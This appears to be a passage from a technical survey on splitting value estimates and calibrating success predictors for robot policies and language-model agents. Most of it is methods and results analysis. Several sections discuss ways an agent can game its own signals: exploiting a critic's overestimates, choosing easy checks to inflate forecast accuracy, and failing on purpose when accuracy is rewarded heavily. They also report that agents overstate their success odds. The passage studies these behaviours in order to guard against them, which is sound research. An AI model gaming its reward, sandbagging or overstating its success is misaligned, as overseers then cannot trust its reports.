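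This makes the task value more useful for predicting how the agent will do once it stops exploring. But the two parts now describe different policies, so their sum is a score for choosing where to explore, not the value of either policy. Diaz-Bone and colleagues report better results than strong earlier methods on a range of control tasks. In a test on a simulated cart and pole, separating the two signals also brought the predicted values closer to the policy's actual returns.

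*GUIDE* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses one critic for the task and another for shaping in a four-legged robot that is given its goal's position only once, at the start. The task critic predicts rewards for reaching the goal and facing the right way, and a penalty for falling. The shaping critic predicts a dozen shaping terms, including progress, collisions and smooth movement. Using a single critic instead lowered the success rate in dense simulated clutter from 99.9% to 88.5%.

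Splitting the value helped this robot learn but made no such difference for Burda and colleagues. Neither group designed the parts for people to read. The robot's collision penalty of 50 counts as shaping, so someone who looked only at the task value could miss a likely collision.

*Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) uses separate critics for a robot's walking, its arm and the timing of its steps. The method rescales each critic's estimates of how good an action was before adding them together, so a part with small rewards can count as much as one with large rewards. The raw values therefore don't show how much each part affected learning. Wang, Jin and colleagues rescale only after adding, which preserves the relative sizes of the critics' estimates.

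### Changing or adding parts after training

In *Strategy Masking*, Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025) used the parts to control an agent. They trained it to play Coup, a card game in which players can lie about their cards. The reward was 10 for winning and 1 each for a successful lie, for catching a lie, and for luring an opponent into a false accusation. The agent learned all four parts but chose its moves using only the part for winning.

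After training, the researchers also gave the lying part a weight. With negative weights, the agent almost stopped lying and won about as often as before. With a weight of 1, up to 70% of its actions were lies, and it won less. These effects are good evidence that the part tracked lying. But the parts still predict what would happen under the old policy, and MacGlashan and colleagues warn that this is true of any change of weights.

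This kind of explanation is also possible for an agent without separate critics. In *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a language model rewrites the code of the reward function so that it returns named parts. The program then simulates what happens after an action and adds up each part separately. The researchers tested this method on a controller for four connected water tanks. The method needs a simulator, and the language model has to split the code correctly. A designer can check that the new parts add up to the old reward, but this doesn't prove that the names describe the parts correctly.

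### VRAIL: weights on features

*VRAIL* (Kim, Jang and Han, 2025) splits the value by features of the state instead of terms of the reward. It alternates between two stages. In the first, an agent learns with DQN, a standard method that estimates Q-values with a neural network. In the second, VRAIL fits a simple formula to the agent's state values and uses the result as the potential for shaping the next round of training.

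The linear version gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features that are present. The quadratic version has a weight for each pair of features. Kim, Jang and Han tested both on Taxi-v3, a small grid where a taxi has to pick up a passenger and drop them off at the right place. The 19 features represent the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location and the destination.

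Ordinary DQN learned the task in 8 of 10 runs, linear VRAIL in all 10 and quadratic VRAIL in 9. The next table shows how many training epochs they needed to reach a given average reward, leaving out the two fastest and two slowest runs of each method:

| Average reward | DQN | Linear VRAIL | Quadratic VRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 600 | 614 | 538 |
| −5 | 612 | 643 | 563 |
| 0 | 648 | 653 | 594 |
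| +5 | 718 | 736 | 660 |

In the linear version, the feature with the highest weight was having the passenger in the taxi. This makes sense, because picking up the passenger is the main step towards the goal.

The paper claims gains in both learning and interpretability, but neither version clearly shows both. The linear version is easy to read but was slightly slower than DQN. The quadratic version was about 8% faster at the highest threshold, but a reader has to interpret a grid of 361 weights. The linear version is also too simple for part of the task, because it has a single weight for being in the left column, which is good if the passenger is waiting there and bad if not.

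The gain in reliability is also uncertain. If DQN and linear VRAIL were equally reliable and two of the 20 runs failed, both failures would be DQN's about 24% of the time. In a further test, the researchers reused a finished linear potential to train ordinary DQN. DQN succeeded in five of five runs with the potential and four of five without it, but a difference of one run is very weak evidence that the potential improves reliability.

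The size of the weights is also hard to interpret, because the agent learns its values from shaped rewards. If every round trained to completion and the fit were perfect, the first round would learn the full values, which would become the potential. The second round would then learn values of 0, because the potential would already equal the full values, and the next potential would be 0 too. Real training stops earlier and the fit is imperfect, but the weights could still depend on when training stops. Adding the potential back to the learned values before each fit would solve this, but the paper doesn't mention doing so.

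Taxi-v3 already gives frequent feedback. When Kim, Jang and Han tried a sparser reward, with 20 for arriving and −10 for illegal actions, the method "didn't work well at all". This is a serious limitation, since sparse rewards are the main reason for shaping. The results show that a simple value formula can pick out a sensible subgoal in one small task, but they give little reason to expect the same in larger tasks.

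### From reward units to probabilities

Each part of a split value is still measured in discounted reward, so the task part is a success probability only under the conditions given earlier. The slow action succeeds 95% of the time, but the task part of its value is 0.62. One way to undo the discount is to also split the value by time, as *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) does. If the task reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the expected reward at each future step is the chance of succeeding at exactly that step. For the slow action, this is 0.95 at the fifth step and 0 at all others.

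But this adds more numbers, and there may already be too many. The Ms. Pac-Man player of van Seijen and colleagues scored 25,304 points, compared with 15,693 for a human, but it relied on almost 1,800 separate predictions. Showing only the most important reasons makes an explanation shorter. Juozapaitis and colleagues designed their charts for experts, and user trials are needed to find out whether other people can use them.

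A designer could also choose the reward terms so that the task part of the value is a probability of success and still counts toward the agent's choice of action. Burda and colleagues give their two heads different discount factors, so a task part could have γ = 1 while a separate part penalizes delay. If the penalty is 0.05 per step of delay and there is no bonus, the fast action is worth 0.80 and the slow one 0.95 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.75. The agent takes the fast action, and an accurate explanation is that this action is 15 percentage points less likely to succeed but saves four steps. The designer has to decide how much probability of success a saved step is worth, and the agent may behave differently from one trained with an ordinary discount.

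## Calibration tests on robot policies

A success predictor trained to output probabilities may still output the wrong ones. It is calibrated if, over many predictions, its probabilities match how often the robot actually succeeds. For example, the robot should succeed in about 70% of the cases where the predictor gives 70%.

A calibrated predictor can still be useless. Suppose a robot attempts equal numbers of easy tasks, where it succeeds 90% of the time, and hard tasks, where it succeeds 10%. A predictor that always predicts a 50% chance of success is perfectly calibrated, because half of all attempts succeed, but it can't help an operator decide which attempts to watch.

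The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, also takes this into account. It is the average squared difference between the prediction F and the outcome Y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower scores are better. If η(F) is the share of successes among attempts with prediction F, the score splits into two parts:

E[(F − Y)²] = E[(F − η(F))²] + E[η(F)(1 − η(F))]

The first part is the calibration error. The second measures how uncertain the outcome remains given the prediction, so it is low when predictions are informative.

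| Predictor | Easy | Hard | Calibration part | Informativeness part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Correct | 90% | 10% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Too cautious | 60% | 40% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Too confident | 100% | 0% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Another common measure, ROC-AUC, depends only on how the predictions rank the attempts. It is the chance that a random successful attempt has a higher predicted chance of success than a random failed one, with ties counting half. The constant predictor gets 50% and the other three get 90%, so ROC-AUC doesn't show that the cautious predictor is off by 30 percentage points.

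### Scoring predictions during an attempt

An operator needs predictions while the robot is still working, but the outcome is only known at the end. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues therefore compare every prediction made during an attempt with its final outcome. They call the average squared error the sequential Brier score, and show that the predictor with the best possible score is the policy's value function. The argument goes as follows:

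1. At some moment, given everything the robot has observed and done so far, the attempt will succeed with probability p.
2. A prediction f has an expected squared error of p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which equals p(1 − p) + (f − p)².
3. Only the second term depends on f, and it is 0 when f = p. The best prediction is therefore the success probability.
4. This is true at every moment, so the best predictor gives the current success probability throughout the attempt.
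5. Under the conditions given earlier, this probability is also the value.

In the original two rooms, the best predictions are 0.81 in room A and 0.9 in room B. Their expected Brier scores are still above zero, at 0.154 and 0.09, because luck affects the outcome. A Brier score is therefore hard to judge without comparing it with other predictors' scores on the same attempts.

### Why the outcome has to be unshaped

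As mentioned earlier, the threshold that Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use to define success can go wrong if the total reward includes shaping bonuses. The problem doesn't arise in their experiments, where the reward only records whether the robot succeeded, but even potential-based shaping can cause it. Under the distance potential, the undiscounted totals in the two-room task are:

| Start | Total after success | Total after failure |
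|---|---|---|
| Room A | 3 | 2 |
| Room B | 2 | 1 |

A failure from room A earns as much reward as a success from room B, so no single threshold can separate successes from failures. With a threshold of 1.5, every attempt from room A counts as a success. A predictor that always gave a 100% chance of success there would have a perfect Brier score of 0, although the robot fails 19% of the time. The score can't reveal this error because it is calculated using the same faulty definition of success.

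Even without shaping, the paper's argument that predicting future reward is essentially enough to predict success holds only for binary rewards. With graded rewards, two policies can have the same average result but different chances of reaching a threshold, as the two sorting arms described earlier did. A designer should first check whether each finished attempt reached the threshold, then train the predictor on that yes-or-no result.

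### Two ways to train the predictor

The training method of Francis-Meretzki and colleagues, TDQC, applies the idea behind the P-value update to neural networks. It minimizes

(f(h₁) − f⁻(h₂))² + … + (f(h_T₋₁) − f⁻(h_T))² + (f(h_T) − y)²

Here hₜ is the history up to step t, T is the last step and y is the success flag. Training moves each prediction towards the next one, and the last prediction towards the outcome. The targets come from f⁻, an older copy of the predictor, which makes training more stable.

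The main comparison is with *SAFE* (2025), a failure detector for vision-language-action models. *SAFE* found that these models' internal activations look similar when the robot is failing, even across different tasks, and trained small networks on the activations to recognize failures.

One version of SAFE is a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. It is trained with every step labeled with the final outcome, using a penalty called cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome. The true probability also minimizes this penalty, so both training methods have the same target. The experiments test which method gets closer to the true probability with limited data.

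The other version computes the failure score by adding a number between 0 and 1 at every step. The score can exceed 1 and never goes down, even if the robot recovers, so it can't be a probability.

A detector can raise useful alarms without calibrated probabilities. SAFE sets its alarm threshold with conformal prediction, which uses the scores of past successful attempts to limit false alarms. If the limit is 10%, at most about 10% of successful attempts should trigger an alarm, as long as new attempts resemble the old ones. This limit doesn't determine how often an alarm is right. If a robot succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts, and the detector raises 9 false alarms and catches 8 of the 10 failures, only 8 of its 17 alarms are right.

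### Results on unseen tasks

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tested predictors for four vision-language-action models without changing the models. All four models attempted LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated household tasks, with 50 attempts per task. The tests also used recordings of real robot arms. OpenVLA controlled a WidowX arm in 532 attempts at eight tasks, and π0-FAST controlled a Franka arm in 780 attempts at 13 tasks. The Franka recordings contain equal numbers of successes and failures by design.

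For each test, the researchers held back two or three tasks and trained the predictors on the others. They repeated this with 21 random splits. Some predictors used the models' internal activations, and others used only the probabilities the models assigned to possible movements. The second kind is useful when a company doesn't give outsiders access to a model's activations.

The next table shows Brier scores on unseen tasks. The first column of scores is for a constant prediction equal to the overall success rate, calculated from the rates in the paper.

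| Model and setting | Constant | Activations, cross-entropy (SAFE) | Activations, TDQC | Movement probabilities, cross-entropy | Movement probabilities, TDQC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.250 | 0.255 | 0.218 | 0.206 | 0.197 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.240 | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.158 | 0.141 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.146 | 0.172 | 0.097 | – | – |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.085 | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.152 | 0.107 |
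| OpenVLA, WidowX | 0.248 | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.344 | 0.192 |
| π0-FAST, Franka | 0.250 | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.243 | 0.228 |

All these predictors are recurrent networks. TDQC beat cross-entropy in 15 of 17 comparisons on unseen tasks, counting those that used a simpler kind of network.

Comparison with constant predictions shows that the success estimates still need much improvement. On the Franka arm, SAFE's recurrent network did worse than always predicting 50%, and TDQC did only moderately better. UniVLA succeeds in 90.6% of its attempts, and always predicting that rate would have beaten every learned predictor in its row.

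Two details of the experiments may have favoured TDQC. The researchers chose its training settings for the best Brier score, but chose those of the SAFE versions for the best ROC-AUC. They also describe giving the rarer outcome, success or failure, more weight, which can distort calibration. If nine in ten attempts succeed and each failure counts nine times, the best constant prediction of success falls from 90% to 50%. The researchers don't make clear whether TDQC used the same weighting.

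The weighting could explain part of the gains for π0 and UniVLA, which usually succeed. But TDQC also improved the scores on the two real robot arms, where the weighting matters little because about half the attempts succeeded.

#### Ranking and calibration can disagree

A better Brier score didn't always come with a better ranking. For OpenVLA on LIBERO, replacing cross-entropy with TDQC improved the Brier score of SAFE's recurrent network from 0.255 to 0.218 but lowered its ROC-AUC from 69% to 65%. On the WidowX arm, SAFE's accumulated score, which isn't a probability, gave the best ranking, with a ROC-AUC of 83% compared with 73% for the best TDQC predictor.

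A better Brier score does not necessarily mean better calibration. The researchers also measured calibration error directly, and it tended to rise and fall with the Brier score for OpenVLA and π0. This relationship was weak for π0-FAST, so lower Brier scores for that model may mostly reflect more informative predictions.

Used directly, the probabilities a model assigned to its movements predicted success poorly. One such measure had a Brier score of 0.899 for UniVLA, close to the worst possible score of 1. A model's confidence in its next movement does not necessarily show how the attempt will end. Predictors trained on outcomes reached 0.107 using the same kind of information. *CalVLA* (2026) uses outcomes to change the model's own movement probabilities, but it tests how well they rank attempts, not their calibration.

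Predictors also transferred badly to a new setting. One trained on OpenVLA's attempts in LIBERO had a Brier score of 0.413 on the WidowX arm, much worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. A predictor's percentages may therefore no longer hold when an operator moves the robot to a new setting.

### Using predictions to choose movements

OpenVLA normally makes the movement it gives the highest probability. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues instead had it propose ten movements at each step, simulated the next step for each, and chose the one with the best predicted chance of success. With TDQC, the average success rate on three unseen LIBERO tasks was 55%, which they describe as an improvement of 13%.

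The 13% gain is in percentage points. This implies a starting rate of 42%, while a relative gain of 13% would imply about 49%. Other tests of OpenVLA on the same three tasks support the lower figure. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) reports success rates of 42%, 46% and 38%, which average 42%, and the rates in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) average 44%. A 13-point gain from 42% is a relative gain of about 31%.

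The same search with a cross-entropy predictor reached 50%. With about 450 attempts per method, the 5-point difference between the two could be due to chance. The search also needs a simulator, or a learned model of what each movement will do, so it can't run directly on a real robot.

Picking the best of ten movements only requires the predictor to rank them correctly. Calibration matters more for a version that searches only when the predicted risk of failure is above 35%. This version avoided almost half of the extra computation but succeeded slightly less often.

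Searching also changes the policy. The predictor learned from ordinary OpenVLA, so even if its initial estimates correctly averaged 42%, they would be 13 percentage points too low for the robot that uses the search. The designer would need new attempts to recalibrate the predictor.

### Time to completion

Some robot critics predict how long a task will take instead of how likely it is to succeed. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, trained such a critic at the company Physical Intelligence for robots that fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. Its value is minus the number of steps left, with a large penalty for failure, so a slow but safe attempt and a fast but risky one can get the same value.

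The critic's full output could help distinguish a slow, safe attempt from a fast, risky one. It gives a probability for each of 201 ranges of value, and the value estimate is the probability-weighted average. A safe attempt should have most of its probability around one long completion time, while a risky one should have some around a short time and some at the failure end. An operator who saw both peaks would learn more than from the average alone.

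Converting a value into a time also requires knowing the task's maximum length, because the researchers divide each task's values by that length so that they run from −1 to 0. If the maximum lengths matched the time limits in their tests, −0.5 would mean 100 seconds left for the espresso task but 300 seconds for the box task.

The predicted time also depends on who produced the training data. The critic first learns from human demonstrations and later from a mixture of demonstrations and the robot's attempts. If the robot is slower than the people who demonstrated the task, the critic's predicted times may be too short.

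Other robot critics use different units. *RoboValue* (2026), a benchmark for comparing them, includes one that predicts the seconds remaining and others that estimate progress. Progress differs from the probability of success, although the two can look alike. A robot that has completed 80% of a task may be stuck. In *Motus2* (2026), a robot tries to put a phone in a box and close the lid. The value rises to 0.60 once the phone is inside and drops to −0.26 only after the robot repeatedly fails to close the lid. The paper warns that these values are for ranking attempts and are not calibrated success probabilities.

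A success probability helps an operator prepare for failure but not predict when the robot will finish. Operators can use an expected completion time for planning, but it can hide the risk of failure, and an attempt that never finishes has no completion time. If researchers leave out failed attempts when they check predicted times, the predictions can look accurate even for a robot that usually fails.

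*RESCUE* (2026), which evaluates alarms for robots, keeps two numbers for each possible intervention: the chance of success within the time left in the current attempt, and the expected cost of eventually completing the task, including any resets and retries.

Suppose a robot has a poor grip on a cup. Carrying on takes 40 seconds and works 60% of the time, while starting again takes 90 seconds and always works. If the robot carries on and starts again only after a failure, the expected time is 40 + 0.4 × 90 = 76 seconds, so carrying on is faster on average. But if a failure would break the cup, the 40% risk probably matters more than saving 14 seconds.

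### Calibrating values that aren't probabilities

Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extend calibration to values with any reward and a discount factor below 1. Long-run returns can be hard to observe, so they check each value against the next step. Among states with the same predicted value, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state should match that prediction on average:

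v(S) = E[R + γv(S′) | v(S)]

Correct values always pass this test, but wrong ones can pass too if their errors cancel out. The researchers therefore bound the total error by adding the calibration error to the smallest error achievable by relabelling the predictions, then multiplying the sum by a factor of at least 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the factor is at least 100, so a calibration error of 0.01 guarantees at best that the typical value error is no more than 1, which is the whole range of values in a task with a reward of 1 for success.

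The correction relabels the critic's outputs without changing the critic. It groups states by their original predicted value and gives each group the average of its next-step targets. It then recalculates the targets with the new labels and repeats both steps, keeping the same groups. One version sorts the predictions into bins, and another keeps the new labels in the original order but allows ties.

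In principle, a designer who doesn't know the potential could use this to make a shaped critic easier to read, by calculating the targets from the task reward alone. With the distance potential, the shaped values are 2.729 in room A and 1.9 in room B. If the two rooms are in separate bins and there is enough data, the first version would relabel these values as 0.729 and 0.9, the correct discounted values without shaping.

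The order-preserving version would fail here because the shaped values are in the wrong order. It would give both rooms the same value, 0.756 if the data came equally from each. Neither version would help if the potential were the value of the best policy and the agent followed that policy, because every shaped value would be 0 and all states would be in one group. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) uses some data from the policy of interest to learn a different way of grouping states, which might separate states with the same predicted value.

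## Experiments with language-model agents

Language-model agents often take dozens of steps, such as searching a shop's website and comparing products, before they receive any reward. As with robots, users can't tell directly from the critic's value estimates whether the agent will finish the task. Trainers also want to know which steps made success more likely.

Reward and success differ in WebShop, a simulated online shop that scores each purchase from 0 to 1 by how well the product matches the request. In one experiment in *From Outcomes to Steps*, an agent averaged 0.81 but bought a fully matching product in only 69% of its attempts. The value estimates of a critic trained on these scores would be ambiguous in the same way as the average for the two sorting arms.

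### Comparing actions far from the end

In the same paper, Liu, Kai and colleagues tested critics trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard method that uses the critic's estimates to assign credit to each action. They stopped agents partway through tasks in WebShop and ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and sampled several possible next actions. They let the agent finish the task several times after each action and averaged the returns. They checked how often the critic ranked two actions in the same order as these averages.

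The critic's rankings got worse with distance from the end of the task, and for the earliest decisions they were close to chance. They improved during training, but not steadily.

Part of this decline may come from the test itself. An early action often changes the chance of success too little to measure reliably with a handful of continuations. Suppose two actions lead to success 50% and 60% of the time, and each gets three continuations. Excluding ties, the better action succeeds more often in only 63% of comparisons, so even a perfect critic would seem to be wrong in more than a third of them.

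Gao and colleagues ran a similar test on ALFWorld with three continuations per action. Their critic ranked 57% of 195 action pairs correctly, and 71% in the quarter of pairs where its estimates differed most. It also correctly ranked 11 of the 12 pairs in which one action succeeded in all three continuations and the other in none.

A critic like this can still be useful. When the agent tried four sampled actions for one step each and kept the one whose next state had the highest estimated value, it succeeded in 70.4% of games. It succeeded in 56.9% when it chose the most common of the four actions instead.

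The correct values in this task are success probabilities, so the critic's weak rankings can't come from mixing success with other rewards. A critic that predicts success instead of return may still compare actions poorly.

### A critic with two outputs

Liu and colleagues' method, SCALE, uses a critic with two outputs, one for the return and one for the probability of success. The return output learns by regression on the observed returns. The success output learns from the final outcome of each attempt with a cross-entropy loss, like SAFE's recurrent network.

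The change in the success estimate p then gives credit to the action in between:

credit = pₜ₊₁ − pₜ

At the end of an attempt, the actual outcome S, either 1 or 0, replaces the estimate. With correct estimates, the original two-room task gives these credits:

| Move | Estimate before | Estimate or outcome after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.81 | 0.90 | +0.09 |
| A to failure | 0.81 | 0 | −0.81 |
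| B to the goal | 0.90 | 1 | +0.10 |
| B to failure | 0.90 | 0 | −0.90 |

The average credit in each room is 0 because the value estimate already accounts for the usual risk of failure. An action's average credit is positive only if it leads to better results than the policy usually gets from that state.

An action may also matter several steps later, so SCALE adds later changes to its credit:

Aₜ = (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ) + λ(pₜ₊₂ − pₜ₊₁) + λ²(pₜ₊₃ − pₜ₊₂) + …

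The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later changes count. With λ = 1, the intermediate estimates cancel, leaving S − pₜ, the outcome minus the current estimate. For a successful attempt from room A, this is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, the sum of the changes 0.09 and 0.10.

SCALE trusts this credit only as far as the success estimates have been accurate. In each round of training, it computes two scores from new attempts, before the critic learns from them:

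- 1 − (Brier score)/(s(1 − s)), where s is the success rate in that round. This is 0 for a predictor that always gives s.
- The explained variance, 1 − Var(S − p)/Var(S), which measures how well the estimates follow the differences between successes and failures.

Negative scores become 0. The product of the two scores, c, is the weight of the success credit, and the total credit is

return credit + β × c × success credit

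where β is a constant. If half of the attempts succeed and the Brier score is 0.15, both scores are 0.4 as long as the estimates are right on average, so c is 0.16. If the same estimates were all 0.2 higher, the Brier score would be 0.19 and the first score would fall to 0.24, but the explained variance would stay at 0.4. A user would want to know about this error, but it does little harm in training, because a constant error cancels from every credit except the last.

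### Does the agent need both outputs?

With the language model Qwen2.5-7B, SCALE had the highest success rates on all three text-based benchmarks:

| Benchmark | PPO | Best other method | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 80.4% | 94.5% | 97.4% |
| WebShop | 68.7% | 79.7% | 83.8% |
| ScienceWorld (science tasks) | 24.0% | 64.3% | 66.5% |

The gains over PPO are large, but several other methods had already achieved most of them. To see which parts of SCALE mattered, Liu and colleagues removed them one at a time from agents based on Qwen3-8B. BFCL-v4 tests whether an agent calls software functions correctly, and AppWorld tests whether it can complete tasks in simulated apps. The scores are averages over four attempts per task, out of 100:

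| Version | BFCL-v4 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Full SCALE | 51.75 | 49.12 |
| No reliability weight | 48.00 | 45.83 |
| Success output, but no success credit | 46.25 | 43.97 |
| No success output | 43.25 | 39.91 |
| Success credit from the next step only (λ = 0) | 39.75 | 31.14 |
| PPO | 36.25 | 26.68 |
| No return output | 29.75 | 20.18 |
| Before training | 31.25 | 13.63 |

Removing the success output lowered the agent's BFCL-v4 score by 8.5 points, and removing the return output lowered it by 22, to slightly below its level before training. Training the success output seems to help even when the agent gets no credit from it, perhaps because it improves what the critic learns about the task.

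It's less clear why the return output matters so much. On BFCL-v4 the reward is 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise, so the two outputs predict almost the same thing. The reliability weight may partly explain this. The weight is 0 when the success estimates are no better than a constant guess, and an agent without return credit then has nothing to learn from. The ablation shows that SCALE, as designed, needs both outputs, but not that return contains information about these tasks that success lacks.

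Without its success output, SCALE still beat PPO by 7 points on BFCL-v4 and 13 on AppWorld, so the success signal can't explain all of SCALE's lead over PPO. This is puzzling because removing the output also removes the success credit and its weight, which should make SCALE much the same as PPO.

The smaller differences may be noise. The BFCL-v4 scores are consistent with a test of 100 tasks with four attempts each, which would have a standard error of about 2.5 points even if all attempts were independent. However, all the trained versions rank in the same order on both benchmarks, which is some evidence that the differences are real.

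### The success estimate as a potential

The credit pₜ₊₁ − pₜ is potential-based shaping, with the success estimate as the potential and γ = 1. SCALE replaces the last estimate with the outcome S, so the last credit is S − p. This is the sum of a task reward S, which is 1 for success, and a shaping term 0 − p, which meets the requirement that the potential be 0 at the end.

With λ = 1, even a bad estimate doesn't change which actions look best on average. Two actions from the same state have the same pₜ subtracted from their outcomes, so only the outcomes affect how they compare. With a smaller λ, later estimates also count. At λ = 0.95 with twenty steps to go, the outcome has a weight of 0.95¹⁹, or 38%, and the later estimates share the other 62%. At λ = 0, only the next estimate counts, unless the attempt ends on that step. In the ablation, λ = 0 did worse than using no success credit.

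The success reward itself can still change what the agent aims for. Adding it to the return credit acts like an extra reward of βc for every complete success. If the task reward also gives partial credit, the agent may take more risks to finish the whole task.

In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) train language models to write proofs for Lean, a program that checks every step. They use the same potential as an ideal, here the probability that the proof so far can be completed, but they don't estimate it. Instead, they give each step of a correct proof a reward of 1. In a failed proof, each step before the first error gets −0.05, and each step from the error onward gets −0.1.

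Kim and Yun show that the rewards along any single proof can be written as differences in a potential. However, this is true of any list of rewards, including the bonuses that taught the bicycle agent to ride in circles. A true potential gives each state one score, but here the same opening steps earn 1 or −0.05 depending on how the proof ends. They treat the potential as a conceptual framework and don't claim that their rewards preserve the best policy.

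### When the estimate trains the agent

In SCALE, the success estimate helps determine what the agent learns, whereas the success table of Cruz and colleagues had no influence on the agent. SCALE's estimate still predicts the success flag, but it is no longer an independent check on the agent, which could learn to raise it without becoming more successful.

Suppose a shopping agent can open one of two pages. The first gives it a 70% chance of success, which the critic estimates correctly. The second gives it a 50% chance, but the critic's estimate stays at 90% until the purchase is complete. With λ = 1, opening the first page gets more success credit on average. With λ = 0.95, the success credit would teach the agent to open the second, worse page if the overestimate lasts 14 steps or longer, because the outcome then has less than half of the weight.

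SCALE has some protection against this. As the agent opens the second page more often, the critic gets more examples of failure there, and its estimate should fall. The return credit may also favour the first page. However, the reliability weight would hardly change, because it is an average over all steps. If the critic's estimates were 0.4 too high on 5% of steps and correct elsewhere, the Brier score would rise by only 0.008.

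None of this helps if the success flag is wrong. In ScienceWorld, an attempt counts as a success if it ends with a score above 0, even if it ends because time ran out. Liu and colleagues call this a loose measure. Many partly solved attempts must still have counted as failures, since the PPO agent had an average score of 0.37 but a success rate of only 24%. Even so, a critic can predict this flag perfectly and be wrong about whether the agent will complete the task.

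A trainer could look for such problems by stopping training and running the agent on new tasks. If the agent succeeds in only 60% of the cases where the critic predicts an 80% chance of success, the estimate is too high for the states that the agent now seeks out. A second predictor, trained on the same outcomes but never used to train the agent, would help find the cause. If both overestimate success, the new tasks may be harder. If only the critic does, the agent has probably learned to exploit the critic's errors.

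The SCALE paper shows that success estimates can help an agent learn, but it doesn't test whether they help people understand the agent.

### Testing the critic's preferences

Gao and colleagues include a check against real outcomes in training. At each step, their agent samples four responses and carries out the first. A second model predicts the result of each distinct action, and the critic assigns a value to each predicted result. Training then makes the action with the highest value more likely, even if the agent didn't take it.

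To check when these preferences are reliable, the method returns the agent to random points in its attempts, has it take a different action and lets it play on to the end. The method sorts the comparisons into three groups by the gap between the critic's values. It then measures how much following the critic's preference would have raised real success in each group over the previous four rounds, and gives no weight to groups with no gain. Unlike SCALE's reliability score, this tests the comparisons that training uses and treats small and large gaps separately.

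Late in training on ScienceWorld, the action the critic rated higher did better in 84% of comparisons with large gaps and different outcomes, but the critic's accuracy was close to chance for smaller gaps. When the researchers gave all groups full weight from the start, the agent improved faster at first but ended up significantly worse.

The full method reached 87.5% on ALFWorld and 52.9% on ScienceWorld, compared with 63.5% and 39.3% for PPO with a similar number of real steps. It also used about three times as much GPU time.

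One ScienceWorld task illustrates how readable the critic's values are. The agent has to select a non-living thing and put it in a box. If it selects air, it can't finish, because air can't be moved. Critics from three training runs assigned selecting air values between 0.03 and 0.34, and going to the hallway values between 0.54 and 0.80. In real continuations, the agent succeeded in 0 of 24 attempts after selecting air and in 19 of 24 after going to the hallway. All three critics assigned the right action a higher value, which is what training needs. But a user who read 0.34 as a 34% chance of success after selecting air would be misled.

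### Forecasts in words

Language-model agents can also state their forecasts directly. In *ANTE*, Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents to write a short forecast before every action. In it, the agent summarizes the situation, predicts whether the next check will pass, and decides whether to trust that prediction or abstain.

In software-repository tasks, the agent usually predicts whether the next check will pass, not whether the whole task will succeed. A prediction of "fail" can be a good sign, for example when the agent has written a script to reproduce a bug and expects it to fail before the fix. In command-line tasks, the agent predicts whether its work will pass a hidden test at the end, which is closer to what a user wants to know.

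During training, the largest model's share of correct forecasts for checks with a clear result rose from 44% to 69%. The forecasts also predicted with 73.2% accuracy whether a whole attempt had solved its task. A separate model trained to judge attempts reached 58.4%, or 63.2% when it could see a correct solution. Some of that gap comes from attempts on which the separate model gave no verdict. ANTE solved 57.2% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, compared with 51.0% for a similar agent without forecasts.

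Ge and colleagues keep some of the separation that SCALE lacks. They train the agent's choice between "pass" and "fail" only on whether the forecast was correct, so a reward for solving the task never directly encourages the agent to write "pass". However, the agent chooses which checks to run, so it could make its forecasts more accurate by running checks with obvious results.

On repository tasks, the agent receives a reward of 0.05 for trusting a correct forecast of a command that runs cleanly, −0.0625 for trusting a wrong forecast, and −0.02 for abstaining. Trusting therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the forecast has more than a 38% chance of being correct, so the agent can do best by trusting a forecast that is probably wrong.

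#### Stated probabilities

Other researchers ask agents for a probability of success, and the answers are usually too high. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models before they started on command-line tasks. On one benchmark, the average prediction was 13 percentage points above the real success rate for GLM-5.2 and 38 points above it for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Asking after the work is done doesn't necessarily help. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model asked at that stage gave an average success probability of 77%, when the real success rate was 22%. Asking the models to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence but didn't remove it.

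Training can make an agent's stated confidence more accurate. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had an agent state its confidence at every step and rewarded it for a low squared error between that confidence and the final outcome. On ALFWorld, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 42 percentage points to below 12, and the agent solved no fewer tasks.

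Rewarding accurate forecasts could lead an agent to fail on purpose, because certain failure is easy to predict. If the chance of success is p and the agent reports p as its forecast, the expected accuracy reward is 1 − p(1 − p). Adding an equally weighted reward of 1 for success gives 1 + p², so a higher chance of success always increases the expected reward. But if accuracy counted twice as much as success, an agent with a 20% chance of success would have an expected reward of 1.88 for trying and 2 for failing on purpose and predicting it. Hathidara used equal weights, the highest weight on accuracy at which failing on purpose never increases the expected reward.

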